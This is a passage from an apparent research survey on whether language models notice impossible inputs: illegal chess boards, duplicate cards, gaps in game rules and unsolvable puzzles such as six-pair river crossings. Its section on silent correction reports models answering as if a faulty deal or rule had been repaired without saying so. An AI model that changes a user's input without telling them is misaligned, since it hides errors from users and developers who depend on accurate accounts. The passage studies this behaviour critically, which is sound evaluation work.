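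A better estimate for ordinary use comes from 500 positions that Hu and colleagues took from real Lichess games after 8 to 20 half-moves. They gave each position to the six models twice, once as FEN and once in words. Of the 6,000 inputs, 284 produced no score. Some of these were failed calls, and a model could also return null if it was merely uncertain, so the false-alarm rate was at most 4.7%. At that rate, at least 13.5% of flags would be right.

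The rate for FEN alone could be higher, since the models may have had more trouble with FEN than with plain words. At most 258 of the 3,000 FEN inputs (8.6%) went without a score, and at that rate about one flag in thirteen would be right. Positions from the first 20 half-moves are also among the most common in chess records. A user who pastes in an endgame might see more false alarms than this, though probably far fewer than on the rotated boards.

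Pooling the models hides large differences between them. For the next table, we again assume that one input in a hundred is illegal, and we count every missing score on the Lichess positions as a false alarm.

| Model | Detection rate | No score on Lichess positions (of 1,000 inputs) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 4 | 67% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 4 | 53% |
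| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 9 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 83 | 10% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | 76 | 9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 108 | 5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest detection rate, but out of 10,000 positions it could wrongly flag about 820 legal ones while catching 96 illegal ones. GPT-5.1 would catch 90 and wrongly flag no more than about 90, so it is the more useful checker unless missing an illegal position would have serious consequences. DeepSeek Chat's flags are also fairly reliable, but it misses more than half of the illegal positions. The order of the top three means little because four and nine missing scores are both very small counts. Kimi's figure may understate its performance, since some of its 76 missing scores could be failed calls.

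Even GPT-5.1 did much worse on unfamiliar boards. It gave no score for 140 of the 1,000 positions in the rotation set, which includes each board before and after rotation. Grok 4.1 Fast gave no score for 528.

### Weak points in the design

Because the instructions contained a checklist, the detection rates show how often the models detected faults when told to look for them. The same models would probably object less often if a user simply asked who was winning. The checklist could also have raised the false-alarm rate by making the models expect illegal positions.

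The required answer format, by contrast, may have made detection harder. The models had to reply with only the three fields, starting with White's score. Because language models write text in order, a model without a separate reasoning stage had to choose between a number and null before it could list the pieces or count the kings in writing. Five of the six models answered this way. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which by default generates reasoning text before it answers.

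Reasoning may have contributed to Gemini's 96.0%, since writing out intermediate steps helped models a lot on ChessQA. But GPT-5.1 reached 90.0% without reasoning. Gemini also left far more of the ordinary Lichess positions unscored, so a tendency to return null may explain some of its lead. Hu and colleagues did not run the same model with reasoning on and off, which would separate these explanations.

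They also ran each input only once. This matters little for the overall rates, because with 500 positions the margin of error from the choice of positions is about 3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4 for DeepSeek Chat, much less than the gap between their rates. It does matter for individual positions, because one answer is not enough to tell whether DeepSeek Chat always accepts the pawn on g1 or would reject it on a second attempt, and therefore whether asking several times and taking a vote would help.

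The researchers accessed the models through the companies' APIs, and a company may filter input before it reaches the model. Some rejections could therefore come from a filter rather than the model, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the service catches bad input, but it does matter for claims about what the model has learned.

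In two of the six patterns of illegal position, the label also often named a violation that the position did not contain. Those positions were still illegal for another reason, so the overall detection rates remain valid. The rates for those two patterns are less informative, because a high rate may reflect how easily the models spot a fault other than the labelled one. Grading the models' error messages against these labels would also be misleading, since a model could name the real fault and be marked wrong.

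Hu and colleagues counted any null value as a rejection, so a model that rejected an illegal board for a false reason still scored as correct. On the rotated boards, more than half of the objections cited kings that were not there, so some rejections of illegal boards were probably also based on the wrong fault. The rate of correct diagnosis is therefore probably lower than the detection rate, by an amount that depends on the model.

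The detection rates and false-alarm rates also come from different collections of positions, so the legal and illegal boards may differ in how many pieces they have, how far the game has gone, and how strange they look. A model that rejected strange-looking boards could score well on the illegal set without checking any rule. Matched pairs, like the scrambled cube and its twisted counterpart in the first section, would rule this out.

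The code, prompts, test positions and raw answers are public, so other researchers could make most of these changes without starting again.

### Swapped knights and bishops

In an older experiment, reported in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could judge legality after a small change to the starting position. They asked models whether four-move chess openings were legal, first under the normal rules and then with the knights and bishops exchanged. In the changed game, White's knights start on c1 and f1 and the bishops on b1 and g1. White can then move a knight to g3 on the first move, but not to f3, which is one of the most common opening moves in ordinary chess.

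Wu and colleagues used 400 openings in each setting. Half were legal in ordinary chess but illegal in the changed game, and half were the reverse. A model that called everything legal, or guessed at random, would score about 50%.

| Model | Ordinary chess | Knights and bishops swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 87.8% | 53.6% |
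| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 60.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude 1.3, told to think step by step | 60.2% | 50.4% |
| PaLM-2, told to think step by step | 48.5% | 51.2% |

GPT-4 had understood the change, at least on the surface, since it always gave the right squares when asked where the knights and bishops started in the new game. It also did not simply ignore the change when judging openings. Every opening was legal in exactly one of the two games, so a model that kept applying the ordinary rules would have been wrong about the changed game whenever it was right about ordinary chess. Given GPT-4's 87.8% accuracy on ordinary chess, it would then have scored about 12% on the changed game. It scored 53.6%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing with 400 questions.

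Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' success on familiar tasks depended at least partly on procedures that did not carry over to altered versions. The false alarms on rotated boards fit this pattern, but the comparison is loose. The rotated boards put pieces on unusual squares without changing any rules, and Hu and colleagues tested single positions, while Wu and colleagues tested sequences of moves. The GPT-4 in this experiment was the March 2023 version, so its scores do not estimate how a current model would perform.

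### When nobody asks for a check

Hu and colleagues tested six models, all from 2025. No one appears to have repeated their test on models released in 2026, or to have published an unprompted version of it for chess. Newer models may read FEN more reliably and may reason before they answer, but neither change guarantees that they will flag an illegal board when the user has asked for something else.

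The closest evidence comes from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which studied language models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. When the researchers gave these models board positions that no legal game could reach, the models still proposed moves. The researchers expected this because training had never taught the models to report an illegal position. They therefore treated the result as an illustration rather than as evidence about whether the models had learned the rules.

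At every layer, a probe of the models' activations could separate legal boards from unreachable ones with an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen unreachable board above a randomly chosen legal one, so 1.00 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The models therefore contained the information needed to tell the boards apart, but still kept playing when given unreachable ones.

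The researchers attribute the perfect score partly to simple differences in counts between the legal and unreachable boards. A probe could pick up these differences without any representation of the rules, so the score does not mean that the models had a concept of legality. The researchers also examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features. In that analysis, unreachable boards lay close to legal boards with similar lines of pieces, so the models seem to have grouped boards more by visible patterns than by whether a game could produce them.

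## Duplicate cards and silent correction

Language models sometimes answer as if an impossible state or a faulty rule had been repaired, without saying that they changed anything. This is called silent correction, and the resulting answer fits a slightly different state that could occur. The model may have noticed the fault and chosen a repair, or it may have counted in a way that happened to hide the fault, but the user sees the same reply in both cases.

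### One ace in two places

In Texas Hold'em, a form of poker, each player gets two private cards, called hole cards. The dealer then lays out five shared cards: three at once (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Suppose a user playing with one 52-card pack holds A♠ K♠, reports a flop of A♠ 7♦ 2♣, and asks for the chance that the turn is an ace. The pack has only one ace of spades, so this deal is impossible.

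A model might count all five listed cards, which leaves 47 cards and two aces, so the chance is 2/47, or 4.3%. Or it might count only the four distinct cards, which leaves 48 cards and three aces, so the chance is 3/48, or 6.3%. A user who saw only one of these calculations would have little reason to doubt it.

The first answer is right if one of the two cards should have been a different ace, such as A♥. If it should have been a card of another rank, such as Q♥, three aces remain among the 47 unseen cards and the chance is 6.4%. The second answer is wrong for any real deal, because a player who has seen the flop has always seen five different cards.

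The better guess is 4.3%, because typing errors aren't completely random, and someone who types the wrong suit probably meant A♥, not 9♣. The 6.3% figure can be defended only by treating the repeated card as unreadable and assuming it is equally likely to be any of the 48 cards not yet named. The turn is then also equally likely to be any of those 48, and three of them are aces. A user can weigh these assumptions only if the model states them.

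Two percentage points seldom matter at a poker table, but the repair also affects whether the player has a pair. The player has a pair of aces and would usually bet if the flop includes A♥, but has no pair if that card is Q♥.

Counting the copies of each card would expose the duplicate. *The Convention Gap* (2026) uses this method for Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. To work out what a player might be holding, it subtracts the copies of each card the player can see from the total number of copies. If two aces of spades are visible in a standard pack, the same subtraction gives 1 − 2 = −1, which is impossible. Counting by rank would miss the error, since 4 − 2 = 2 is a plausible number of remaining aces.

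### Rules that the models filled in

Better evidence of silent correction comes from a study of faulty rules. In General Game Playing, a program receives a game's rules, written in a logical language called the Game Description Language, only when it is about to play. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four language models rules in this language and compared the models' answers with an exact simulator's.

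A state in this language is a list of facts, such as which piece is on which square. After each move, the simulator discards the list and builds a new one from the rules, so a fact survives only if some rule produces it again. If a player owns wheat and no rule carries it over to the next turn, the player loses it.

The researchers tested models on four tasks across 35 games, including chess, checkers and a Rubik's Cube. The models had to give the state after one move, list all legal moves, give the state after a series of moves from the start, or choose a legal series and give the resulting state. The table shows the average share of answers that exactly matched the simulator, and its results for the last two tasks are for series of five moves.

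| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five chosen moves and the final state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

One of the games, *farmers*, has a gap in its rules. When a player buys or grows one kind of goods, no rule preserves the other kinds the player already owns, so they vanish. The game is still playable, but its author presumably did not intend this. The two Gemini models, whose errors the researchers examined most closely, assumed the missing rules were there and produced states that made sense as trade but were wrong under the rules they had been given.

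When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omissions, though it had worked around them while simulating the game. This result comes from one model and one game, and the question hinted at a fault. The researchers do not report asking the same question about a game with complete rules, so the model's false-alarm rate is unknown.

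The models may have been silent because the prompts allowed only the requested data, with no explanations or comments. A model that spotted the gap had nowhere to mention it, so the results can't show whether the models would have said something in a normal conversation.

Świechowski and colleagues do not count how often silent correction happened, but their scores for *farmers* give a rough idea of when it might matter. Starting from the initial state, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right 95% of the time after one move and 30% after five. Its average over all 35 games fell much less, from 86.3% to 73.4%. The steep drop in *farmers* would make sense if the gap matters only once players own several kinds of goods, but ordinary mistakes also accumulate over five moves, and the scores do not separate the two causes.

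The models also kept facts that the rules remove. In two small versions of checkers, the initial state lists both black and white squares, but the rules for later states cover only the black ones, where the pieces move. The simulator therefore drops the white squares after the first move, but the models often kept them, as someone picturing a real board would.

This probably explains an odd pair of scores, although the paper does not make the connection. In the smaller version, *checkersTiny*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 100% of the time when it received a state and one move, but never when it had to start from the initial state and apply one move. Its partial score on the second task averaged 0.526. This score is the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. An answer that was correct except for keeping every white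 square would score a little over 0.5, because white squares make up half the board.

Familiar names may encourage these repairs, because a model that reads about farmers, buying and growing can rely on what it knows about owning things. When the researchers replaced the names in the rules of the five-move task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings and to 52.3% with unrelated English words, so misleading names did more harm than meaningless ones. These averages don't show whether renaming the goods in *farmers* made silent correction rarer, which would require a count of the corrections.

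### When a repair helps the user

A silent correction does little harm when every plausible repair leads to the same answer. Suppose a player holds 7♠ 7♥ and the four shared cards after the turn are 7♦ 7♣ 2♣ 2♣. Whatever the extra 2♣ should have been, nobody can have a better hand than four sevens at that point. A model can therefore answer correctly without mentioning the repeated card, though mentioning it would be considerate.

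With A♠ K♠ on a flop of A♠ 7♦ 2♣, different ways of correcting the duplicate ace lead to different advice, so the model needs to say which correction it chose or ask the user. A clause such as "assuming the flop ace is the ace of hearts" would be enough, and it would also let the user catch a wrong guess or a misreading by the model. Catching misreadings matters because many models in Hu and colleagues' chess test objected to kings that were not on the board.

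The right response also depends on what the user is trying to do. Someone playing *farmers* for fun is probably happy to keep the wheat. The game's designer, who is checking whether the written rules work, needs to see the wheat disappear, and a model that restores it hides the bug. Similarly, a programmer who has written a card dealer and forgotten to remove dealt cards from the pack needs to be told about duplicates. About 18% of that program's five-card deals will contain a repeated card. If the programmer pastes some of those hands into a chatbot and gets sensible poker advice each time, the bug may go unnoticed for a while.

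Test writers can also make silent repairs. The web page *playing set* describes an informal trial of older models, including GPT-4o, on the card game Set. Players look for three cards that are all the same or all different in each of four respects: shape, number, colour and shading. The layout given to the models lists each card as a code followed by a description. For two cards, the number in the code doesn't match the number in the description: `D3GO` is described as "Two outlined green diamonds" and `S3GO` as "Two outlined green squiggles".

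The layout contains five Sets according to the codes but only three according to the descriptions. The page marks GPT-4o as finding one of five, so its answer key follows the codes. A model that used the descriptions and found all three Sets would have lost marks for missing two that the descriptions rule out.

### Why poker benchmarks say little about duplicates

Language models have played a great deal of poker in tests, but a program deals the cards, so the models never see a faulty deal. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player Hold'em with decks shuffled in advance. Two models played each sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, so that neither gained much from lucky cards. Poker players call this format "duplicate poker", but the name doesn't refer to duplicate cards.

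The program looks for rule violations only in the models' actions. A model that takes an illegal action gets another try. If the second action is also illegal, the program folds the model's hand when there is a bet to match and otherwise checks (passes without betting). A model can win a lot of chips under these rules without having to assess whether a deal is possible.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) also used a game engine, to run 1,000 hands among seven models. Its scoring is slightly more relevant here because it includes a check for "card hallucination", in which a program searches the model's written reasoning for any card that is neither in its hand nor among the shared cards. The check compares the model's text with the deal but assumes the deal itself is valid.

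The check would also miss a duplicate that the model invented. If a model holds A♠ and writes that A♠ is also on the flop, the program finds no error because the card is in the model's hand. Singla and colleagues also filter out `As`, the usual abbreviation for the ace of spades, so that the program doesn't mistake the English word "as" for a card.

Some poker tests cannot include an ordinary duplicate card. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 Good Poker Players?* (2023) looks at decisions before the flop, when there are no shared cards yet, and describes hands by type. For example, `AKs` means an ace and a king of the same suit. This notation could express a duplicate only as a "suited" pair such as `AAs`, since two aces of the same suit would be the same card.

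### A test for duplicate cards

A brief search for poker studies found no test that deliberately gives a model a repeated card. The search did not cover blackjack, mahjong or hands dealt by the models themselves, where such tests may exist. A suitable test would not be hard to build.

A test for duplicate cards would use pairs of deals that differ in one symbol. For example, the player could hold A♠ K♠ in both deals, with a flop of A♠ 7♦ 2♣ in the faulty deal, which repeats the ace of spades, and A♥ 7♦ 2♣ in the valid one. Both deals have an ace in the hand and another on the flop, so a model that only reacts to seeing two aces will treat them alike. The researcher would measure how often the model detects faulty deals and how often it wrongly flags valid ones, and check whether it names the repeated card.

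Every prompt would also have to specify the pack, because repeated cards are legal in many games. The Chinese game GuanDan, for example, uses two 54-card packs with jokers, and the prompt in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) gives the total as 108 cards. Casinos often deal blackjack from several packs. A mahjong set has four of most tiles, so the fault would be a fifth copy. Hitori puzzles start with repeated numbers, which the solver has to shade out. A useful second control would be to state that the cards in the faulty poker deal come from two packs, which would make the deal valid without changing any cards.

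The distance between the copies should vary. They could be next to each other in the player's hand, or one could be in the hand and the other on the river, with several rounds of betting described in between. If the model detects fewer duplicates as the distance grows, it probably has trouble comparing distant parts of the text. If it misses even adjacent copies, distance is not the main problem.

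A card can appear many times in a long prompt even when the deal is valid. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' format, the prompt includes all the earlier hands in the current sequence of 100, and the same ace can turn up in dozens of them. Even within one hand, the record repeats the flop when the turn and river are dealt. In their sample hand, the queen of spades appears four times, although it was dealt only once. A test should include valid deals with repeats like these as controls, to find out whether the model is tracking cards or just spotting repeated text.

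Each deal would appear in both a prompted check and an unprompted version. The unprompted version would ask only for the chance of an ace on the turn and let the model answer in its own words. The model should give the chance as an exact fraction, because that shows which cards it counted. "About 6%" could mean 3/48, 3/47, or 6/99 (the correct answer for two ordinary packs).

After the model answers, the experimenter could ask it to write out the deal it used. If it writes A♥ where the prompt had A♠, it has changed the card without saying so. If it copies both aces of spades and still reports no problem, it probably never compared them. This question has to come last because writing out the cards might lead the model to detect the repeat. With 400 pairs in each condition, the margin of error on a detection rate would be at most about five percentage points.

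A separate experiment could have models deal the cards. The researcher would ask for two two-card hands and five shared cards, nine in all, and use a short program to check for repeats. Drawing each card at random from a full pack would produce at least one repeat in about 52% of such deals. A model with a much lower rate might be keeping track of the cards it has dealt, or it might be reusing a few familiar deals, so the program should also count how many different deals the model produces.

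## Puzzles and plans that have no solution

Checking the starting state of an unsolvable puzzle doesn't reveal the problem, because the state itself is valid. If a model looks for a solution and doesn't find one, the puzzle may be impossible or just too hard for the model. To justify answering "no solution", the model needs an argument that covers every sequence of actions, like the one about even numbers of litres in the first section.

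Solvable and unsolvable puzzles can also look almost identical. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be together. If the boat has three seats, five pairs can cross but six cannot. A solver can make many legal crossings with six pairs without learning that the task is impossible, and trying everything by hand would take a long time. Each of the 2n people and the boat can be on either bank, so Utsho and colleagues put the number of arrangements for n pairs at 2²ⁿ⁺¹. For six pairs that is 8,192, though many of these break the rule.

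### Blocksworld in 2024

Blocksworld is a standard test problem for planning programs. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and an action moves one block that has nothing on top of it. A goal is a list of conditions such as "A is on B". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, could recognise goals that no plan can achieve.

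The researchers took 100 solvable problems with three to five blocks and made each one unsolvable by adding a condition to its goal. For instance, if a goal required A on B and B on C, adding "C is on A" would require a circular tower. They described the problems in PDDL, a formal language for planning, so that the model could not treat the goal as possible by interpreting "A is on B" loosely as "A is on C, which is on B".

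Impossible goals in Blocksworld are easy to detect. A player can always put every block on the table and build any arrangement from there, so a goal is impossible only when no arrangement of the blocks meets all its conditions. A model can find the contradiction by comparing the conditions with one another, without searching for a plan.

In a second version, random strings replaced the familiar names, so the model had to work from the stated rules alone. The table gives o1-preview's results.

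| Response | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called an unsolvable instance unsolvable (of 100) | 27% | 16% |
| Returned an empty plan for an unsolvable instance | 19% | 5% |
| Wrote a full plan for an unsolvable instance | 54% | 79% |
| Wrongly called a solvable instance unsolvable (of 600) | 0% | 11.5% |

Valmeekam and colleagues counted empty plans as wrong, because an empty plan is correct only when the starting state already meets the goal. o1-preview may have returned some of them to indicate that no plan exists, but it gave no explanation with them. Even if all of them count as detections, it missed more than half of the unsolvable instances with ordinary names.

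The model solved 97.8% of the 600 solvable problems with ordinary names, so an inability to plan does not explain why it was poor at recognizing unsolvable ones. Whenever it called an ordinary Blocksworld problem unsolvable, it was correct. Earlier models generally did not call any problem unsolvable.

With random names, the flags were close to worthless, because the detection rate was only 4.5 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, which is within the margin of error for 100 unsolvable instances. In a test with equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems, about 58% of the flags would be right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The names may not explain the whole drop, because the prompts for this version also included a worked example, unlike those for ordinary Blocksworld. An example with a complete plan could encourage a model to produce another.

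These results are now mainly of historical interest. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati first published them in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a week after o1-preview was released, and noted that this early version seemed to have a cap on how much it could reason per problem. The UnsolvableQA results below come from models about a year newer.

### Why six pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat

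In 2025 a dispute broke out over whether researchers had marked models down for failing to solve an impossible version of River Crossing. In this puzzle, n actors, each with their own agent, must cross a river in a boat that has k seats and cannot travel empty. On either bank or in the boat, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) traces the puzzle to a collection from about the year 800, in which three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross.

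Efimova gives the smallest workable boat as two seats for up to three pairs, three seats for four or five pairs, and four seats for six or more. The limit for three seats follows from the fact that whenever there are agents on both banks, each bank must hold only complete pairs. Otherwise, some actor would be with somebody else's agent and without their own.

Suppose six pairs start on the left bank. The boat has only three seats, so the six agents can't all cross together and must at some point be split between the banks. The trip that splits them carries at most three agents, so at most three complete pairs are on the right bank when the boat lands.

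The boat now has to go back. It can take all the agents on the right back to the left, which undoes the split. Otherwise the trip must leave complete pairs on both banks, so it has to carry complete pairs, and the boat's three seats have room for only one pair. That leaves at most two pairs on the right and at least four on the left, with the boat on the left.

From here the solver can send one pair across, which brings the number of pairs on the right back to three at most. To do better, the solver would have to bring over all the agents still on the left in a single trip, but there are at least four of them and only three seats. The number of pairs on the right therefore rises and falls but never exceeds three, so the six pairs never all get across.

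With five pairs, only three agents are left behind at the crucial moment, and they just fit in the boat. The same argument limits a two-seat boat to three pairs, so the limit for a boat with k seats is 2k − 1 pairs when k is 2 or 3. A four-seat boat has no limit, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and repeating this moves one more pair to the far bank each time.

The limit was well known before 2025. In 1998 the computer scientist John McCarthy published a list of variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. *LLM+AL* (2025) includes the one in which the boat holds three, which lets five missionaries and five cannibals cross, but not six of each. Efimova proves that any solution to either of the two puzzles can be turned into a solution to the other, so they have the same limits.

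### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, including River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

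River Crossing used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for anything larger, so every instance with six or more pairs was unsolvable. The prompt asked how the group should cross and required a complete list of moves. A simulator replayed the moves and checked whether everyone had arrived safely. No answer to an unsolvable instance could pass, including a reply that the task was impossible.

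Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out the error and argued that the models had received zeros for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". Lawsen is right about the error, but the claim about the models goes beyond the evidence, since the paper quotes no River Crossing answer in which a model recognises that the puzzle is unsolvable. A model that wrote an illegal plan for six pairs would also have scored zero.

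Lawsen credits Claude Opus, a language model, with writing most of the comment, and Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying that it was meant as satire. Its calculations about the Tower of Hanoi also needed corrections. The point about six pairs still holds, because the argument above proves it independently.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. They wrote that larger groups need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle enough to make it less suitable for testing planning. They also argued that their main finding still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. Three pairs can cross in a two-seat boat in 11 trips, so the models were failing at a solvable puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, made only about four valid River Crossing moves before its first error, though it was almost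 perfect on a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) partially replicated the Apple study with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found much better performance. It used only solvable instances, with between 2 and 100 pairs and boats with two to four seats, and ran each combination ten times. The model had little trouble with two-seat boats, including the three-pair puzzle that the models in the Apple study had failed to solve. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. It did worst on five pairs with three seats, followed by four pairs with three seats.

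The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the solution takes little planning. A solver that finds the routine of sending two pairs over and one pair back can repeat it until everyone has crossed, which takes 197 trips. Completing them all without an error is still an achievement. No such routine works for five pairs in a three-seat boat, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

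The replication partly supports both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the puzzle with three pairs, so failure at that size is not a general limit of reasoning models. But the failures that Shojaee and colleagues observed at three pairs were real, and the impossible instances did not cause them. Although the replication was meant to respect the limit on which puzzles are solvable, its discussion describes puzzles with more than five pairs and three seats as having a broader range of solutions, when they have none.

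Nobody in this dispute measured how often a model recognises that six pairs cannot cross with three seats. Shojaee and colleagues gave no credit for recognising it, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left out the impossible instances. A later paper, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), also left them out of its dataset. It confirmed the limits for two and three seats, then switched to four seats for larger groups. A researcher could easily test recognition directly by asking about six pairs with three seats and six pairs with four, accepting "impossible" as an answer, and comparing how often the model gives that answer in each case.

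The length of a model's output is not a reliable sign that it has recognized a puzzle as impossible. In the replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens per request on the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzle became too large for it, at around eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret this as the model implicitly treating the task as unsolvable. But the Tower of Hanoi has a solution for any number of disks, so if the model was giving up, it was responding to difficulty. The same drop on an impossible puzzle would not show that the model had detected the impossibility.

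### How UnsolvableQA builds impossible puzzles

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that lets a model distinguish impossible problems from ones that are too hard for it. The dataset, UnsolvableQA, has 899 test problems, 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable. The instructions tell the model to answer "unsolvable" if it believes a problem has no solution, and "beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning and is likely to get the answer wrong. This is a prompted check, since every prompt mentions that the problem may be unsolvable.

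The test set includes five kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Task | How the unsolvable items arise | How a program confirms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | Combine all the given numbers by arithmetic to make 24 | Random sets of numbers, kept if they have no solution | Tries every possible expression |
| Hamiltonian path | Visit every point of a network exactly once | Networks with dead ends, bottlenecks or separate parts | SAT solver |
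| Hamiltonian cycle | The same, ending where the route began | As for paths | SAT solver |
| Hitori | Shade squares in a grid of numbers until no row or column has a repeat | Grids with no valid shading | Constraint solver and a connection check |
| Maze | Find a route from start to finish | A wall across a junction that the routes need | Searches outwards from the start |

A SAT solver is a program that checks whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. For a route through a network, each value records whether a statement such as "point 7 is fourth on the route" is true. The conditions require every point to have one position and points in neighbouring positions to be connected. A later section explains how such programs can prove that no solution exists.

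Changing one number can make a Game24 problem impossible. The numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8 give 24 as (1 + 1 + 1) × 8, but 1, 1, 1 and 7 cannot make more than 21. The checking program uses exact fractions because rounding could make it label a solvable problem unsolvable. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 give 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but ordinary computer arithmetic can give a result just under 24.

In Hitori, several rules together can produce a contradiction. The solver must shade squares to remove repeats, but no two shaded squares may share a side, and the unshaded squares must stay connected. In a 4×4 example from Peng and colleagues, the top row reads 4, 2, 3, 3, and the last column reads 3, 2, 2, 2 from top to bottom.

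Only one of the three 2s in the last column may stay unshaded. Shaded squares cannot touch, so the solver has to keep the middle 2 and shade the others. The 3 in the top right corner touches one of these shaded squares, so it must stay unshaded. That forces the solver to shade the other 3 in the top row. The corner is now cut off, with shaded squares to its left and below it, so the puzzle has no solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave essentially this proof.

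Deciding whether a large network has a Hamiltonian path is hard in general, but Peng and colleagues inserted specific obstacles that can be easier to detect. For example, no cycle can pass through a point with only one connection, and a model can spot such a point by counting connections. Blocked mazes test search better because they closely resemble open ones, and a model may have to follow a route a long way before reaching the extra wall.

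### Results by puzzle

The next table gives the percentage of solvable problems each model solved, followed by its detection rate on unsolvable ones. "Competition maths" refers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students.

| Problem type | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low effort | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 98.0 / 77.5 | 14.0 / 50.0 | 94.0 / 94.0 |
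| Hamiltonian cycle | 83.5 / 94.0 | 8.3 / 82.0 | 100.0 / 98.0 |
| Hamiltonian path | 84.0 / 96.0 | 50.0 / 86.0 | 100.0 / 90.0 |
| Hitori | 70.0 / 86.0 | 6.0 / 12.0 | 98.0 / 100.0 |
| Maze, easy | 100.0 / 98.9 | 95.0 / 100.0 | 99.0 / 94.6 |
| Maze, hard | 98.0 / 98.0 | 86.0 / 94.0 | 96.0 / 91.0 |
| Competition maths | 85.0 / 40.3 | 61.7 / 42.5 | 95.0 / 21.2 |
| Average | 88.4 / 84.4 | 45.9 / 66.6 | 97.4 / 84.1 |

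Peng and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 at its low reasoning setting, so its column does not show what it could do with more reasoning. All three models date from 2025.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same average detection rate, but Gemini does better on the puzzles (94.6% against 91.7%) and detects only about half as many contradictions as DeepSeek in the maths problems. The average therefore doesn't show that a user checking puzzles would choose a different model from one checking maths problems. It also depends on the mix of problems. Mazes make up two of the seven groups, so doing well on them raises a model's average a lot.

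The mazes distort the results of weaker models even more. Before any special training, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B had a higher average detection rate than the larger Qwen3-4B (41.7% against 38.8%), though it solved only about half as many of the solvable problems. Its advantage came from the mazes. It detected 85.6% of the blocked easy mazes but solved none of the open ones, so it may have been calling nearly every maze unsolvable. Without the two maze groups, its detection rate is about 25%, lower than the larger model's rate of about 30%.

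Peng and colleagues do not report how often models wrongly call solvable problems unsolvable, but this false-alarm rate cannot exceed the share of solvable problems a model failed to solve. Gemini 3 Pro solved every solvable network problem, so it raised no false alarms there. On Game24, it detected 94% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly flagged at most 6% of the solvable ones. Its detection rates on both tasks therefore reflect an ability to tell unsolvable problems from solvable ones.

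The same calculation is of little use for GPT-5.1 at low effort. The model correctly identified 82% of the networks without a Hamiltonian cycle but solved only 8.3% of those with one, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 91.7%. It may have recognized the unsolvable networks, or it may have called most networks unsolvable after failing to find a cycle.

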